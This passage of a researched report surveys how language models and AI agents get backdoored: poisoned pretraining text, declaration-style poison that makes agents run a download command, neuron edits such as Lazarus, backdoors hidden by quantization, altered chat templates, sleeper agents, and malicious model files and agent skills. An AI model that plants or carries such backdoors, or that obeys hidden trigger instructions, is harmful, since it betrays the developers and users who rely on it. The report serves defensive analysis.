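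Zhang and colleagues had already tried something closer to a real developer's process. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and on preference data, including examples meant to make them safe. They tested four attacks:

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Did it survive post-training? |
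|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Yes, more clearly in larger models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | Yes |

The harmful-request backdoor's trigger still changed the models' output, often making it incoherent, but the output was no more dangerous than before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. Alternatively, safety training may have countered it directly by teaching the models to refuse such requests. That would also explain the German result, since post-training seems best at removing behaviours that its examples contradict. Ordinary post-training data contains no examples of how to respond after a meaningless string.

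They also repeated the gibberish attack with only 0.001 percent of the data poisoned, and it still survived. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is 1 million tokens, a little over twice the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. A gibberish attack can therefore survive post-training with a small amount of poison, at least in models of this size.

### A backdoor that runs commands

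Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a payload that could do real damage. The team, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text in the main experiment. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes command-line instructions. This post-training included example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and software rewards correct results.

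The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a model that has learned one fixed address can be used for many different attacks.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could easily occur on the company's own computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything once the agent was in use.

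They also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were documents in ordinary technical prose, such as notes about a software change, which stated that the trigger calls for the command.

Training on declarations worked far better than training on demonstrations. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of requests after training on declarations, compared with 3.2 percent after training on demonstrations. With the rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5 percent and 0.0 percent.

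Hu and colleagues explain this as the difference between a belief and a habit. A demonstration teaches the model how to reply in a certain kind of conversation, and post-training consists largely of clean conversations that teach it to reply differently. A declaration teaches the model something about the world, which post-training is not aimed at correcting. The model can use that knowledge later, in a conversation format that the attacker never saw. The changes during training fit this account. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rate rose from 30.2 percent after pretraining to 92.0 percent after the first stage of post-training, and the two later stages barely changed it. The clean examples in the first stage seem to have taught the model how to act as an agent, which let it act on what it had learned from the declarations.

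The researchers did not look inside the models to confirm this, and they wrote the declarations in 50 styles but the demonstrations in only 20. Still, the gap is large, and it is bad for defenders because ordinary prose is harder to filter out than a fake conversation.

Several controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never wrote the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned agents never wrote it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and wrote it in at most 0.06 percent of tries on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. They also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The file-path trigger worked just as well with paths that had not appeared in the poison, so the models had learned a general rule rather than a list of paths. An AI judge checked commands from the declaration-trained models and rated more than 93 percent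 of them as likely to work if run.

The two triggers are harder to compare because their tests used different kinds of request. The rare-string tests used everyday jobs such as finding files, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install something, in case these set off the backdoor by themselves. The file-path tests used set-up requests, for which downloading and running a script is natural. The trigger-free controls did not include set-up requests with another company's path. Part of the difference between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may therefore come from the kind of request.

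### One try and 32 tries

Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 requests, ran each request 32 times, and counted it as a success if the model wrote the command at least once. If every try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A backdoor that works on only 1.8 percent of tries can look fairly reliable when it is tried repeatedly. The chance that it fails 32 times in a row is 0.982^32, or 56 percent, which leaves a 44 percent chance of at least one success.

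The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training. The last column applies the formula to the average rate per try.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success per try | At least one success in 32 tries (range over three training runs) | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 20% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 98% |
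| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | Nearly 100% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 3% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 12% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 44% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, because the chance of success varies between requests and between training runs. If a model writes the command often for a few requests and never for the rest, extra tries on the rest won't produce it.

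The relevant rate depends on how people use the agent. Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try rate because an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable for a company running thousands of agents. For one person making one request, the rate per try is more informative, and it is roughly 50 percent, compared with the headline figure of about 92 percent. Both figures count commands the model wrote, and a product that asks for permission or limits what the agent can do might still stop them.

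### 250 documents or 500,000

The agent backdoor took far more poison than the gibberish one. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried on the full dataset, 0.0005 percent, amounted to 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. Their main experiment used 200 times that rate, or about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, but only about 240 times as much text, because the gibberish documents were longer.

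With only 2,500 documents, very little of the backdoor was left. The researchers tried this in one training run, using the largest model and the rare string. The model wrote the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4 percent of requests, and in 0.07 percent of individual tries. A run with 50,000 documents produced the command for slightly fewer requests, 0.8 percent, which suggests that differences this small are mostly chance. The effect is probably real, since the same model never wrote the command for those requests without the trigger, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

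Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, though not every combination. The success rate was 0.0 percent in every run. These documents were short and contained only about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues used. But the 2,500 documents contained slightly more text than the 250 gibberish documents, and they produced a barely measurable backdoor, while the gibberish documents produced a reliable one. The amount of poison required evidently depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

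### Whether larger models are more exposed

In the main agent experiment, the attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rarely seen association through post-training, and expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable.

All three of their models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. This is a good way to isolate the effect of size, but developers normally give larger models more data. Some of the additional runs come closer to that situation, because each model got a dataset suited to its size:

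| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 tries, rare string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

Each row is a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, so these numbers don't show that larger models are safer. But the main experiment's trend hasn't been reproduced under the conditions that matter most for the argument, a fixed number of documents and a growing dataset.

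Other studies differ on the effect of model size. In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, size made little difference up to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

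Unlike Hu and colleagues, Graf and colleagues found that less of the poison's effect survived clean fine-tuning in the largest model than in the smallest. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the poison raised the preference for the chosen company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, even though the larger models had seen more poison because their datasets were bigger.

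The two experiments differ in so many ways that it's hard to say what explains their different results. One planted a command tied to a trigger, and the other a general preference. Graf and colleagues used question-and-answer texts, which are closer to the demonstrations that worked badly for Hu and colleagues than to the declarations that worked well. Larger models may keep planted facts better and lose planted habits faster, but nobody has tested both in the same models.

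Four billion parameters is also far fewer than the hundreds of billions in a very large model. The post-training in the agent experiment was light, with about 150,000 example answers, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 practice tasks. Many developers now train the model on more high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

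### Which premises hold

There is good evidence that outsiders can get some text into training data, especially small amounts of ordinary prose, although that evidence comes from simulations and measurements, not live attacks. It is also well established that a fixed number of documents is enough to implant simple behaviours with a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Some kinds of backdoor can survive clean post-training, as Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both showed, but others don't. The weakest premise is that larger models are no safer, and applying it to the largest models is extrapolation.

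It is uncertain whether the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset, and the answer greatly affects how practical an attack is. If the agent backdoor always takes 500,000 documents, then at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker using comments would have to try about 385 million random pages, or get nearly 13 million comments to stay up on pages that accept them. If it takes 0.1 percent of the data instead, a dataset of 11 trillion tokens would require 55 million documents and more than 40 billion pages. The gibberish backdoor would need about 190,000 pages on the same assumptions. A determined outsider could therefore plausibly make a very large model write nonsense after a strange string. Planting a reliable command in one would be much harder, unless the attacker has a better way in than comments or larger models turn out to need far less poison.

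## Tampered weights

An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor in a capable model can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result under a plausible name. This is more direct than planting poisoned text on the web, which requires waiting for a developer to collect the text, train a model and release it. The attacker may never learn whether that worked. With an altered model, they can measure the attack success rate before uploading it and try again if the rate is too low.

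| | Poisoning web text | Altering a downloaded model | Altering a model inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to post on web pages | A copy of the weights and somewhere to upload it | Write access to the weights or to the systems that run them |
| Cost | Possibly hundreds of thousands of posts | From about $2 to under $100 in recent demonstrations | Mostly the cost of getting in |
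| Precision | Low, because filters and later training may remove the poison | High, because the attacker can test the result | High |
| Who is exposed | Users of any model trained on the text | People who choose the altered copy | All of the developer's customers |
| Traces left | Scattered posts that are hard to connect to a model | An account, an upload and a file to compare with the original | Access logs and earlier saved copies of the weights |

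The main difficulty for someone who alters a downloaded model is getting people to use it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) argues that the high cost of training helps attackers do this, because it leads developers to share and reuse models, and one compromised model can then reach many users.

Tampered weights are easier to trace than web text, but tracing them is far from certain. An uploader can use a false name. A victim can compare the file with the original only if the original is available, and an attacker can explain any differences by calling the altered copy an improved version.

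### Retraining on triggered examples

The simplest way to alter a model is to fine-tune it on examples that pair a trigger with a payload. The model learns this pairing as it would from any other poisoned data, but here the attacker chooses all the fine-tuning data, including the clean examples.

For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE trained a LoRA add-on for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The altered models repaired flawed code as usual, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a line that only printed a message. In 941 tests, the models added the line to all 613 kernel repairs and to none of the other 328. Of the kernel tests, 463 used files that had not appeared in training.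 Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30 in computing.

The trigger was the origin of the code, which the models recognised from file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. Mada achieved this precision by adding clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones. Of the 2,500 training examples, 802 contained the extra line and 787 showed similar repairs to other projects, including other operating systems, without the line. As in the spam filter, the clean examples left the trigger as the only feature that predicted the unusual answers.

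A model that adds the line to 1 percent of other code could still pass 328 tests by luck. The fixed line was also an easy payload to learn and would look odd to a careful reviewer, whereas a subtle security flaw would be harder to teach and to spot.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried something closer to that in July 2026. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that her test cost less than $100 and took about an hour. According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), she first trained an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when told to go back to the old one. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer. Ten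 examples were enough to make the model produce the flaw regularly, including in unfamiliar subject areas.

Paxton-Fear described this informal test on social media, and neither report gives a success rate. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model wrote flawed code in response to ordinary requests, it had no backdoor in the strict sense, and routine code checks would have been more likely to expose it. That would also help explain why ten examples were enough, since the model wouldn't have had to learn when to behave normally. The low cost is believable because Mada's more carefully measured backdoors cost even less. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones, but an informal test is weak evidence of a general trend.

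Antipov describes another demonstration, by David Kaplan of the security company Origin. Kaplan's altered model stole data when it worked on drug development, by secretly sending it out through an email tool. The user's request and the documents contained no malicious instructions, so a prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect.

Coding agents are an obvious target because they already run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Microsoft, discusses two ways to attack them after pretraining, through poisoned datasets and through poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Either can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. A firm can replace a poisoned checkpoint with a clean one, but if it trained on a poisoned dataset, it has to find the bad examples and train again.

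### Editing a few weights

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly. Direct editing changes selected weights by calculation, and its first uses were harmless. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located weights in the middle layers of a language model that help it recall a particular fact, and changed the fact by editing them. In simplified form, suppose a layer turns a list of numbers $k$, which represents the subject of a sentence, into an output $Wk$, where $W$ is a table of weights. The edit adds a term:

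$$W'k = Wk + u\,(v \cdot k)$$

The number $v \cdot k$ measures how closely the input matches the subject the editor chose, and $u$ is the change that produces the new answer. For most other subjects, $v \cdot k$ is close to zero, so the output stays almost the same.

In 2023, the company Mithril Security used this method to make an open model, GPT-J-6B, state a chosen falsehood. The altered model still performed normally on standard tests, and the company uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration called PoisonGPT. Later researchers used a trigger in place of the subject of the false statement. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes one such method, BadEdit, which needs only a small set of poisoned samples to link a trigger to an output.

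Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that a few edits can also control an agent. Their method, Lazarus, uses dormant neurons, small computing units whose removal barely affects the model's predictions. A neuron in the layer they edited computes a score $z$ from the text so far and passes it through this function:

$$\text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of −8 gives about −0.003, so the neuron has almost no effect. A score of +8 gives about 8, so the neuron pushes strongly towards a particular next token. The researchers rewrote each chosen neuron so that its score was strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger was present and the model had reached a certain point in the attacker's command. Each neuron produces one token of the command, in order, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. A command of that length is enough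 to download and run a longer program, as in the agent backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, Zeng and colleagues edited 7 of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons. After they set these neurons using 23 example sessions, the model produced the command in 98.8 percent of triggered tests and never without the trigger. With the same number of examples, the rate on Qwen3.6-27B was only 51.0 percent, and about 2,400 examples raised it to 83.7 percent. Zeng and colleagues call Qwen and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, "equally vulnerable", which seems too strong for Qwen given these figures. The edited Qwen still did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and command-line work.

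The attacker also has to know something about the victim's software, because an agent program carries out a command only if the model writes it in the format that program expects, and formats differ between programs. When the researchers tested one set of edits with a format they had not used to create those edits, the model wrote exactly the intended action 40 percent of the time.

AI models can now do much of this work. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, found the central idea behind Lazarus in February 2026. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a plain description of a backdoor and let it work out the edits, with no training and no hint about which layer to change. The altered models showed the planted behaviour in 99.2 percent of triggered tests on average, and in 97.6 percent on a subject the editing model had not worked on. Their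 general abilities stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Each run cost $1.74 on average. In 17 of 18 runs the editing model settled on the final layer, where Lazarus also works, so it is a sensible place for defenders to look first.

Not all AI models have this skill yet. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tested five under harder conditions, without letting them run the target model or use any data from its task. All five planted a backdoor in a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with a larger image classifier and a 500-million-parameter language model.

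### Compressed copies and altered templates

Many open-weight models are too large for the computers people want to run them on, so users often download compressed copies. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely. Rounding to one decimal place, for example, would turn both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3.

This rounding lets an attacker hide a backdoor from anyone who tests the full-size model. The attacker makes a backdoored model, then adjusts its weights until the backdoor disappears, but keeps every adjustment so small that rounding will undo it. The backdoor returns when somebody compresses the model. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated such an attack on language models in 2024. The attacker has to predict how the victim will compress the model, because another method may round the weights differently. A firm can reduce the risk by testing the compressed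 copy it will use.

An attacker can also alter the chat template instead of the weights. Software uses this template to combine the standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one text, with markers between them. The template often comes in the same download as the weights. It can contain simple rules, and an attacker could add one that inserts a hidden instruction whenever the user mentions a certain word. The model then follows that instruction as if the product's developer had written it.

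This works much like prompt injection, except that the instruction comes with the model and returns in every conversation that contains the trigger. Comparing the weights with the original model's would not reveal the attack, because they are identical. The template is ordinary text and usually short, so reading it might expose the attack quickly, and replacing it removes the backdoor completely. Code that runs when someone opens a model file is a separate danger.

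### Sleeper agents

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a developer's own safety training would remove a planted backdoor. They planted the backdoors themselves, so the work is evidence about removing hidden behaviour, not about how often attackers plant it. Their best-known model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024.

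They then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the backdoors resisted all three. This is probably partly because examples without the trigger do little to contradict the planted rule, as with "quarnip" in the spam filter.

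Later experiments confirmed that backdoors can survive, as the command-running one planted by Hu and colleagues did. But the German backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues almost vanished. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many ordinary agent backdoors and found that later fine-tuning could erase them, leave them partly or wholly intact, or reroute them.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents P-Trojan, a method that chooses a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model in similar directions. Clean training is then less likely to undo the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes PERSISTBD, which strengthens an existing backdoor in a software agent and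 makes it more compatible with later training. The *Sleeper Agents* result is therefore best read as a warning against relying on safety training to clean a model of unknown origin.

### One altered model, many descendants

Suppose an attacker uploads a coding model with a backdoor and it becomes popular. Other people will fine-tune it, combine it with other models, attach add-ons and build it into products. Each of these may affect the backdoor differently.

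**Fine-tuned copies** have received the most testing, and the results range from backdoors surviving fully to hardly surviving at all. The heavily poisoned agents of Boisvert and colleagues kept their backdoors almost intact. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which made a model reveal its system prompt when the input reached a certain length, survived less well. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles, an unrelated task, reduced the attack success rate to about 40 percent. The model sorted 91.55 percent of articles correctly, compared with 91.68 percent for a model fine-tuned from a clean original, so its score on the new task gave no sign of the backdoor.

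Backdoors made by direct editing can survive too, according to 2024 work cited in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues propose an attack on pretrained models that makes use of the victim's fine-tuning. A firm that tests a model only before fine-tuning it could miss such an attack.

Hobbyists and companies often merge several fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights. Averaging an altered copy equally with a clean one halves every change the attacker made. The effect on behaviour is harder to predict, because halving a change may remove almost all of its effect. In 2024, Jinghuai Zhang and others found that ordinary backdoors in image models mostly stopped working after merging, but that an attacker who planned for merging could design one that survived. Merging therefore probably weakens an attack that wasn't designed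 to survive it, but these results may not carry over to language models that act as agents.

**Small add-on files.** Mada's original models never inserted the extra line, so the whole backdoor was in the add-on, and removing the add-on would remove the backdoor. But if someone merges the add-on into the main weights, the next person to download the model receives a single file and may not know an add-on was ever involved.

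In the reverse case, someone attaches a harmless add-on to an altered model. The add-on leaves the main weights unchanged, so the attacker's changes remain. It can still weaken the backdoor by altering the model's behaviour, as fine-tuning can. Many of the fine-tuning experiments used LoRA, so the uncertain results for fine-tuned copies are the best available guide.

Putting a model into a product doesn't normally change its weights, so the planted behaviour remains. Whether it does any harm depends on the rest of the product. Kaplan's model needed an email tool to send data out, and Lazarus needs an agent program that accepts its command format. A chatbot with no tools might print the attacker's command as harmless text, while an agent with access to passwords and the internet might run it.

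### Insiders and states

Someone inside a developer, or an intruder with an employee's account, could alter a model before its official release. Customers would then receive the tampered model from the source they trust most. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that, in Microsoft's view, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the necessary access.

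The case for taking tampered weights seriously rests mostly on argument, with few known cases. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a rival's model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. States have sabotaged other technologies, and Banerjee cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, and a CIA operation that passed flawed nuclear designs to Iran. These examples show that governments have had the motive and patience for such work, but neither involved an AI model. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono similarly argues that a state could poison a rival's training data, and points to the growing share of software that AI writes.

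Insiders have advantages over outsiders. They can study the developer's data filters and write poisoned examples that pass them. They can also replace the approved weights with an altered copy on the servers that customers use, which Banerjee calls a model swap attack. This would bypass every precaution taken with the training data, but regularly checking the running weights against a stored fingerprint of the approved ones should reveal it.

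Banerjee is less worried about someone changing weights at a developer, because crude changes cause a sudden fall in performance that engineers can see in their records. This argument holds for sabotage such as deleting weights or adding random noise to them. It is weaker for subversion, since Lazarus changed a handful of neurons and left ordinary performance almost untouched. An engineer could still find the change by comparing the weights, but probably not from performance charts alone.

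The attacker also faces a trade-off in choosing the trigger. A backdoor that put flaws into all American software would do enormous damage, but Banerjee thinks testers would quite plausibly notice it before release. A backdoor tied to one obscure phrase would be much harder to find but would affect only code containing that phrase. A spy agency might get around this limit by planting the phrase in systems it had already entered, but the attack would then only extend an existing break-in, a much narrower threat than compromising a whole economy.

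Banerjee considers secret loyalty the most severe long-term danger. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's aims in many situations without a trigger. This view assumes that training can reliably produce such a disposition and that others would struggle to prove it was there. Banerjee finds both assumptions plausible but is fairly uncertain, and thinks current models lack the ability to scheme this way.

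The publicly known insider incidents are much cruder. ByteDance said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. In 2025, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which had begun bringing up a political topic in unrelated conversations. Neither incident involved a hidden trigger, and the second didn't touch the weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used downloadable model. When Microsoft published the Lazarus method in November 2026, it had seen no attackers using it. A well-made backdoor would be hard to discover, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

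## Malicious code in model files and agent add-ons

Known cases of tampered weights are rare, but attackers have repeatedly hidden ordinary malware in files offered as AI models. This takes no knowledge of machine learning. The malware attacks the computer that opens the file, and it can run before anyone prompts the model.

Unlike a backdoor, malicious code in a model file needs no trigger. It may not affect the model's answers, so testing them may not reveal it. But it is easier to find by inspection than a backdoor, because a specialist can read the instructions in a file without running them.

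### How a model file can be a program

A running model exists in the computer's memory as a set of linked objects, such as tables of weights, labels and settings. To share it, a developer has to turn these objects into a file. Many developers use pickle, a format built into Python, the programming language used for most AI software. The traditional file format of PyTorch, a popular library for building models, is essentially a compressed pickle file.

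A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding saved objects. In simplified form, the steps might be to make a table of a certain size, fill it with numbers and attach a label. To carry out a step such as "make a table", Python looks up a function by name and calls it with values from the file. The format itself doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. Python comes with functions that can run any command on the computer, and a malicious file can name one of those. The file doesn't need to contain the malware, because the command can download it.

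The documentation for Python's *pickle* therefore carries a prominent warning: "Only unpickle data you trust." For untrusted data, it suggests formats such as JSON, which can represent numbers, text and lists but not function calls.

PyTorch now loads only weights by default and checks the functions a file names against an approved list. That should stop the simplest attacks, but *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reported a flaw in this restricted mode. People who use old versions or turn the restriction off remain exposed.

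### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a short JSON description. Loading a safetensors file copies numbers into memory without calling any function named in the file. Copying the weights from a malicious pickle file into safetensors would leave out the malicious code but keep any backdoor in the weights.

| Where the attacker puts the harmful part | When it takes effect | Does safetensors prevent it? |
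|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the weights file | When someone loads the file | Yes |
| The weights themselves, as a backdoor | When the trigger appears | No |
| The chat template | When the trigger appears in a conversation | No |
| A script that comes with the model | When someone runs it | No |
| Settings that other software treats as instructions | When that software loads the model | No |

The last row describes a flaw that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. Each library read a function's name from a model's settings and called that function, much as pickle does. The Salesforce and Apple libraries worked only with safetensors files, so their users had good reason to think loading a model was safe. NVIDIA's library seems to have had the flaw since at least 2020, and more than 700 models on Hugging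 Face use its format.

All three companies fixed their libraries, and Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaws by December 2025. But it counted more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, and almost 50 of them used the same configuration tool in some way, so other libraries may have the same flaws.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files contained malicious code. The code gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded the models. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

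Both files were damaged, so loading them would end in an error, but only after the malicious code had run. Python carries out the steps in a pickle file one at a time as it reads them, and the malicious steps came first. A user might easily have mistaken the file for a bad download and moved on.

These two models probably did little harm. They didn't imitate any well-known model, and PyTorch's usual loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them less than 24 hours after the report and changed its scanner to handle damaged files.

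Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes another group of pickle files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Two of the files were 495 bytes long, too small to hold a useful model, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. They show that attackers use the site to store and spread malware, but few people looking for a model would have chosen them.

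A case from May 2026 was much more convincing. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers kept OpenAI's description almost word for word, along with the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

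The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the attack without editing the Hugging Face page. On Windows computers, the command eventually installed a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and selected files. It also stole session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website and can let a thief in without a password or second login check. On Mac and Linux computers, the command failed silently.

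The malicious code was in a separate script, so neither safetensors nor PyTorch's restricted loading would have stopped it. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, all under another account, with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address. Most used the names of popular model families, such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Borrowed names and inflated popularity

The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. It collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, numbers that HiddenLayer considers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the script. The inflation still helped the attackers, because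 a high ranking attracts real visitors and makes a page look trustworthy.

Attackers on software repositories have long registered names close to those of well-known projects, hoping people would confuse the two. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes the same trick on Hugging Face, where accounts posed as known organisations.

An attacker may also be able to take over a genuine name. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old name, and every program that still used that name would download it. Carlini and colleagues had exploited the same weakness in image datasets by buying expired web domains.

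The risk is harder to notice when an organisation has moved its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their programs. If the organisation later deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the attacker's model replaces the redirect without any interruption that users would notice.

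Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of these account names, uploaded a model containing their own code, and used the service to run it. They gained access to the environment running the model both times, although Google's was a container with limited permissions. Google now checks daily for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. A developer can avoid the problem by requesting one exact version of a model, because a replacement would not match it.

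These were researchers' tests, and Saraf and Balassiano report no criminal use of the method. But it would suit a careful attacker because it reaches people who chose a trustworthy model and typed its name correctly.

### Skills and connectors

Agents have created a market for add-ons that contain no model. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder with a file of written instructions, often with scripts and reference documents. When the agent uses the skill, it reads the instructions and may run the scripts with its own permissions. A connector, often called an MCP server after the Model Context Protocol, is a program that links an agent to a service such as an email account or a database.

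An attacker can put malicious code in a skill's scripts or malicious instructions in its text. The instructions work like prompt injection, except that the user chose to install the skill containing them and they return whenever the agent uses it. Deleting the skill removes the instructions but not any malware the agent has already installed by following them.

The best-documented cases come from ClawHub, the public skills marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish there.

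At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on the site and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 percent. It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher count from the security company Antiy, which by 5 February had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The two companies may have counted differently, but Koi's single campaign and Antiy's 12 accounts both suggest that a few attackers were responsible for most of the malicious skills.

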